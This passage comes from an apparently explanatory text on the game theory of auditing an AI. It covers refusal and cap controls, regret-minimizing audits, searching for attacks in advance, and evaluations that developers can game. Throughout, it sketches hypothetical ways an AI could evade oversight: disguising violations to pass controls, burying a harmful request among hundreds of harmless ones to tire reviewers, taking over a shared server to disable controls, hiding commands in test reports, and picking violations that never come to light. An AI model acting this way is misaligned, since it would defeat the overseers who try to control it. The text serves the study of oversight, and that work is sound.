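Refusal usually blocks more useful work than a cap does, because it stops harmless unfamiliar actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose the AI's legitimate work is worth 50 a day and the control refuses a tenth of it. The overseer then loses 5 every day for certain. Under the cap, the overseer would lose 5 from unmodeled actions only if the AI did the worst it could. Refusal is therefore easier to justify for an AI that does routine work, such as processing invoices, than for one that does research, where much of the value comes from methods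 nobody has approved yet.

This guarantee also assumes that the control never mistakes a violation for an approved action. If the AI chooses the disguise most likely to get C past the control, and that disguise works with probability m, the expected loss from C is 20m. The ceiling of 2 then holds only if m is at most 1/10, or at most 1/100 if C causes a loss of 200 instead of 20. An overseer who relies on refusal no longer needs to know what C is, but does need a control that can reliably tell approved actions from the AI's attempts to imitate them.

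The protection the list gives depends largely on how narrowly it defines an approved action. If "edit a file" is on the list, the AI can plant a security hole without doing anything unapproved. If the list approves only particular edits, someone has to examine each one, which is the complete review that the overseer didn't have the resources for. The approved actions also have to be safe when combined.

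A cap and a refusal rule can back each other up. The next table assumes that C causes a loss of 200 and that each control fails one time in ten when the AI tries to get past it.

| Controls | Ceiling if the controls always work | Ceiling if each fails one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Cap of 5 | 5 | 24.5 |
| Refusal | 2 | 20 |
| Both, with independent failures | 2 | 2.45 |
| Both, with failures that always coincide | 2 | 20 |

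The last two rows differ because controls that share a weakness can fail together. If both controls run on the same server, an AI that takes over the server can switch off both. Similarly, three checks that all miss the same things are little better than one.

Many overseers will want people to review refused actions, so that useful ones can go ahead. These reviews take time from the people who carry out the audits, and the AI influences how many reviews there are. It could submit hundreds of harmless but unfamiliar requests and put C among them. Reviewers who have just approved 99 harmless requests may not look closely at the next one. The overseer can limit how many requests it reviews each day and leave the rest blocked, but then it loses more of the useful work the reviews were meant to save.

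## Learning about new attacks from repeated audits

An overseer that audits the same AI every day can revise its audits over time. If losses keep coming from an area it rarely audits, it can audit that area more often, even if its loss table had no column for the violation. It has to adjust quickly enough to limit the damage, but if it moves all its audits to the site of the latest loss, it becomes predictable.

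### Changing the audit probabilities after each loss

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2011), in *Regret minimizing audits*, worked out how a hospital could learn from repeated audits when some employees look up the records of celebrities or relatives without a medical reason. In each round, such as a day or a quarter, employees open records of several types, and the hospital decides how many of each type to inspect within its budget. The method needs no model of the employees' incentives. It allows for the worst case, in which they act together, know the method and adapt to it.

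The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the hospital's total loss over many rounds minus the total loss from the best single fixed choice in hindsight. (This is not the minimax regret discussed earlier, which concerns uncertainty about the AI's utilities.) If the best fixed plan would have spent 40 percent of the budget on celebrity records, a hospital with low regret does almost as well as if it had followed that plan from the start. The algorithm has four steps.

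1. Give every possible audit choice a weight, with all weights equal at first.
2. In each round, pick a choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Observe the outcome and estimate the loss that every other choice would have brought.
4. Raise the weights of the choices that would have done better than the current mix, lower the rest, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose the AI from the example with violations A and B discovers an unmodeled violation, D. The AI hides a command in the test reports that damages any system that reads them, for a loss of 20. An audit for B examines the reports and would prevent the loss, but an audit for A would not. Under the 2/3 policy, D has an expected loss of 13.3 a day.

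Now let the overseer use the algorithm for 100 days, and suppose it learns every evening what it would have lost under either audit. With N audits, T rounds and losses of at most M, a standard version of the algorithm keeps the average expected regret per round to at most

M · √(ln N / 2T) = 20 · √(0.693/200), or about 1.2.

If the AI commits D every day, the overseer soon audits almost entirely for B.

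| Day | Probability of auditing for A | Expected loss from D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 5 | 28% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 |

The expected total over 100 days is 64, compared with 1,333 under the 2/3 policy.

The AI could respond by switching to A once the overseer has moved its audits to B. The bound still holds, and it also limits the loss. Whatever the AI does over the 100 days, it takes its actions in some proportions. By von Neumann's theorem, at least one fixed audit would have had an average loss against those proportions of at most 4.6, the minimax value of the table with A, B and D. The overseer's average expected loss is therefore at most 4.6 + 1.2 = 5.8, even though it never knew that D was possible.

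A hospital knows less than this overseer, because it can't tell whether the accesses it didn't inspect were violations. It has to estimate the losses in step 3. In one of Blocki and colleagues' examples, employees open 250 celebrity records, 10 of them improperly, and the hospital inspects 125 of these accesses and finds 7 violations. A simple estimate would double this to 14. The estimate is too high, but such errors do little harm if they average out to zero and are independent from one round to the next. Under these conditions, the average regret is at most about

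2√(2 ln N / T),

with losses measured on a scale from 0 to 1. This is four times the bound for an overseer who sees everything. Earlier bounds for games with hidden information grew with the cube root of N, which matters because N can be large. In the hospital example, the budget allows about 50,000 combinations of inspections. The cube root of 50,000 is 37, while the square root of its logarithm is only 3.3.

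Even so, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 50,000 choices and one round a day, the hospital would need about 24 years to bring the bound down to a tenth of the largest possible loss. If it considered only eleven ways of dividing the budget, it would need about five years. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice. An AI that completes thousands of tasks a day also provides many more rounds, but only if the overseer finds out about the losses just as quickly.

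### Losses that low regret does not prevent

Violation C, passing customer records to an outsider, causes a loss of 20 under either audit. If the AI commits it every day, the overseer loses 2,000 in 100 days. The overseer's regret is zero, because using the best fixed audit every day would also have led to a loss of 2,000. The algorithm can learn about violations missing from the table's columns, but it can't make up for an audit missing from the rows. Only a new type of audit would help, such as one that examines outgoing data.

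Adding audits to the list raises the bound slowly, since it depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from two audits to a thousand raises the bound from 1.2 to 3.7. The difficulty is inventing an audit for an attack that nobody has thought of.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) reaches a more optimistic conclusion by assuming that every attack shows the defender what to defend. The defender protects a network and at first knows none of the routes an attacker could take. After each attack, it sees the route used, which in effect adds a missing row to the payoff table. It can then spend on defending that route, gradually moving money there from routes the attacker hasn't used. Given enough rounds, the attacker's return on the cost of its attacks is at most slightly higher than under the best fixed defense, which the defender could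 have designed only with complete knowledge of the network.

The result requires that the defender can move its budget without penalty and that no single attack is catastrophic. Barth and colleagues have in mind intrusions such as the theft of credit card numbers, which harm a company but don't destroy it. An average is the wrong measure for an irreversible loss. Over 100 rounds with two audits, the bound of about 1.2 a day adds up to 118, or nearly six losses of 20. This ratio holds at any scale, so if the worst violation would destroy the company, the guarantee allows almost six more such violations than the best fixed audit. The cap described earlier, which limits the loss from any action, keeps losses small enough to learn from.

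The overseer also has to notice the losses. An audit that misses a violation records it as compliance, so the overseer needs some other way to learn of it. Blocki and colleagues assume that each violation the hospital misses has a fixed chance of coming to light anyway, through a government audit, a whistleblower or a leak. An AI that can choose its violations would prefer ones that never come to light. If nobody traces the leaked customer records, C adds nothing to the losses the algorithm learns from.

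Hidden losses can even lead the algorithm to learn the wrong policy. The hospital's losses in this model are damage to its reputation, which is greater when an outsider discovers a violation than when the hospital does. Suppose the damage is 10 when an outsider discovers it and 1 when the hospital does, and outsiders discover 5 percent of the violations the hospital misses. The average damage is then 0.5 for a missed violation and 1 for a caught one, so the algorithm learns to inspect nothing. Datta, Blocki and colleagues write in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* that the law and the market have to make auditing worthwhile for the organization. An overseer of AI would do better to count the harm from violations instead of the damage to its reputation, but it can only count harm that it discovers.

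### When the AI reacts to the audits

Regret compares the overseer's choices with a fixed alternative while holding the AI's past actions constant. But the AI might have acted differently if the overseer had audited differently. Suppose an audit takes staff time worth 3 and prevents a violation that would cause a loss of 2. If the AI violates every day, the best fixed choice in hindsight is never to audit, so the algorithm ends up not auditing and the overseer loses 2 a day. But if auditing slightly more than one day in ten would deter the AI, as in the earlier example with g = 1 and c = 9, the overseer could have lost about 0.3 a day.

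Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, acknowledge that the 2011 method may be far from optimal against a rational adversary. They define a stronger form of regret, in which the adversary in the comparison reacts to the defender's choices for up to k rounds and then forgets them. This adversary resembles a temporary employee, who leaves after a few audit cycles. But if the adversary never forgets, no algorithm can keep this stronger regret low in every game. For example, an adversary might base all its later behavior on the defender's first move, which the defender can't take back. A model that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones is like the temporary employee, while one that can read old audit logs is closer to the adversary that never forgets.

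An overseer who knows the other side's payoffs can do better. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang study an agency that pays benefits according to what applicants report about themselves, for example which of m brackets their savings fall into. In each round, the agency announces how often it will audit each report, and the applicants respond with whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. The agency doesn't know how many applicants belong in each bracket, and the mix can change every round. With n applicants and T rounds, the algorithm's total regret is of order

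n√(T m² log m),

so the average per round shrinks toward zero. This regret does take into account how applicants would have responded to other policies.

The algorithm works because only about m² audit policies are worth trying, or 100 if there are ten brackets. The agency can find the best one by using them and observing its own results. But to list these policies, it has to know the payments and penalties, and every possible lie has to be one of the m reports. The agency therefore learns how many people might lie, but not about any new way of lying.

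### Searching for attacks before the AI uses them

With all of these methods, an overseer learns about an attack only after it has caused a loss. The overseer can instead search for attacks in advance, and the double oracle algorithm is a systematic way to do so. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) credits the algorithm to McMahan and colleagues, who published it in 2003.

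1. Solve the game using only the audits and attacks listed so far.
2. Search all possible attacks for the one that does the most damage under the resulting audit policy, and all possible audits for the one that does best against the AI's current mix of attacks.
3. Add both to the table and solve it again. Stop when neither search finds an improvement.

Suppose the overseer starts with both audits but only violation A, and that A, B and D are the only possible attacks.

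| Attacks in the table | Probability of auditing for A | Value of the table | What an exact search finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | D, with a loss of 20 |
| A and D | 3/13 | 4.6 | nothing worse than 4.6 |

The algorithm stops at the true minimax value without listing B, which has an expected loss of only 0.7 under the final policy. Schmid explains that when the table stops growing, its solution is also optimal in the full game, and that the table is often still much smaller than the full game at that point. With two audits, two well-chosen attacks are always enough to determine the value, and with ten audits, ten are enough. But the algorithm may need many rounds to find them. In the worst case it lists every action, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

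The final value depends on which attacks the search finds. If it misses D and finds B instead, the overseer settles on the 2/3 policy, with a value of 2. The next search finds nothing worse, so the algorithm stops, even though D would cause an expected loss of 13.3.

Finding an attack proves that the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss from that attack, but a failed search gives no upper limit unless the search is guaranteed to be thorough. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) studies searches with such a guarantee, which always come within a factor α of the best response. For example, if a search always found an attack at least half as damaging as the worst one, then finding nothing above 4.6 would limit the loss to 9.2. In very large games, researchers replace the exact search with reinforcement learning, which often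 finds strong attacks but has no known α.

Red-teaming, in which people or AI models attack a system to expose its weaknesses, is a search of this kind. If a red team finds no attack worse than 2, that result depends on the red team's abilities as well as on the system. If the team draws 1,000 attacks at random and none exceeds the ceiling, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.3 percent of such attacks would. But if there are a million possible attacks, up to 3,000 could still exceed the ceiling, and an AI that knows about one of these can use it every time.

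The algorithm also suggests that a red team should know the current audit policy and attack that policy, since the worst attack depends on it. When the overseer always audits for A, the worst attack is D, but when it always audits for B, the worst attack is A. The team therefore needs to search again whenever the policy changes. The overseer also needs people looking for new audits, because discovering C doesn't reduce the loss until someone finds an audit that catches it.

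### Poker programs that re-solve the game

Poker programs once handled a bet outside their model by treating it as a similar modeled bet, which made some of them easy to beat. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, had their program calculate a reply to the actual bet. The program adds the bet to its model, solves the rest of the hand from that point, and repeats this whenever the opponent makes another unmodeled bet.

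The poker program can't solve the rest of a hand in isolation, as Brown and Sandholm show with a coin game. One player sees how a coin landed and either sells it or plays on. A sale is worth 0.50 if the coin shows heads and −0.50 if it shows tails. If the player plays on, an opponent guesses the side, and the player loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The opponent's best policy is to guess heads 25 percent of the time, because a player who sees heads can sell for 0.50 instead. An opponent who looked only at the guessing stage might guess each side half the time. If the two sale values were swapped, the opponent should guess heads 75 percent of the time. When the program re-solves a hand, it therefore takes into account what the opponent could have won by making a modeled bet instead.

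Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit of re-solving in a simplified form of poker with bets of half the pot, three quarters of the pot and the whole pot. They left the three-quarter bet out of one player's model. That player's exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it treated the missing bet as one of the other two, and 119 to 150 when it re-solved, depending on the version of the method. Their program Libratus used re-solving in January 2017 to beat four top professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands.

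The poker program could do this because it had the rules of the game. It had left out the three-quarter bet to save computation, but once an opponent made that bet, it could generate every legal continuation, the probability of every card and the payoff at the end of every hand. The bet was also visible immediately, and the opponent had to wait for a reply. An overseer may not see violation C at all, and has no set of rules from which to calculate what the outsider can do with the records.

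The closest equivalent is a control that holds back unfamiliar actions until the overseer has worked out their consequences, though the overseer can get those wrong too. Brown and Sandholm prove that if their estimates of what the opponent could have won elsewhere are off by at most Δ, one version of their method has an exploitability at most 2Δ above the lowest that re-solving could achieve. As with errors in a loss table, this bound helps only someone who can estimate the error.

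### Attacks that sensible play never reveals

The economist Burkhard Schipper studies games in which players don't know all the available actions and may find out about them by playing. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), he distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities, from discovery, which adds new ones.

In Schipper's simplest example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She thinks the agent has two options, and delegating is better for her under either one. He also has a third option, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he takes the third option, and she discovers that it exists. The next time, she does the job herself. Nothing further can surprise either of them, so Schipper calls the new situation a self-confirming game. He proves that in every finite game of this type, some path of rational play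 leads to a self-confirming game.

Players can reach that point without discovering everything. In another example, each player has an action that the other doesn't know about. The principal discovers the agent's hidden action as before. The agent would discover hers only if he made a move that looks worse to him than another, so he never does. Everything he sees is consistent with his incomplete picture of the game. Her hidden action would have led to the best outcome for both of them, so the principal would gain by telling him about it, if the game allowed that. Schipper points out that in other games no player has a reason to tell the others.

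An overseer who follows the minimax policy for A and B can get stuck in the same way. The general review described earlier might reveal C, but it catches neither A nor B. In a table with columns only for A and B, the review is never better than an audit for A, so the minimax policy never uses it. The overseer can keep auditing the program and the test reports without finding anything that contradicts its table, and an AI that commits C has no reason to mention it, so the overseer may never discover C.

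To discover C, the overseer has to run some audits that are wasteful by its own calculation. If it spends 5 percent of its days on the general review, 65 percent on A and 30 percent on B, the ceiling for A and B rises only from 2 to 2.1. Suppose the review always recognizes C. If the AI commits C every day, the overseer will almost certainly discover it within 100 days, but if the AI commits C only once, the chance of catching it is 5 percent.

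### Widening an evaluation with outside feedback

Companies that develop AI models often know more about possible tests than the models' evaluators do. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyze an evaluator who wants models to do well on every task that matters to society, but knows only some of those tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, a developer who wants a high score has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed set and scoring rule, there are cases in which the resulting model is worse for society than the best one possible.

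The evaluator can do better by keeping its list private and drawing tasks from it at random. A developer who doesn't know the list has to prepare for every task that might be on it, including tasks the evaluator has never heard of. In an ordinary audit game, only the draw has to be secret. Here the evaluator also benefits from hiding which tasks it doesn't know about. An overseer would benefit in the same way if the AI avoided violation C because it wrongly believed that someone checks for it.

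The advantage wears off as the developer sees more of the tests. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round and there are F tasks in total, Truong and colleagues' limit on the harm from this leakage after t rounds is proportional to

kt/(kt + F).

With 400 tasks and 4 revealed per round, the fraction is 9 percent after 10 rounds and 50 percent after 100. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier.

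The evaluator can recover only by continuing to add what it has missed, which requires information from outside its own tests. Truong and colleagues suggest using user reports of failures the tests didn't predict, and systematic reviews of which languages and types of reasoning the tests cover. They simulated the process with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of exam questions. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator at first knew only the 90 tasks that required no skills outside a particular four. Without corrections, the harm from leakage kept growing over 200 rounds. When the evaluator moved 10 or 20 percent of its testing toward newly discovered gaps in each round, the harm peaked and then declined.

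In the simulation, the evaluator is most likely to discover the largest gaps, as it would if users complained most about the failures that affected them most. But some failures produce no complaints. For example, customers whose records an AI has leaked may never learn where the leak occurred. Even when evaluators know about a gap, they may be slow to fill it. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a public evaluation of language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.
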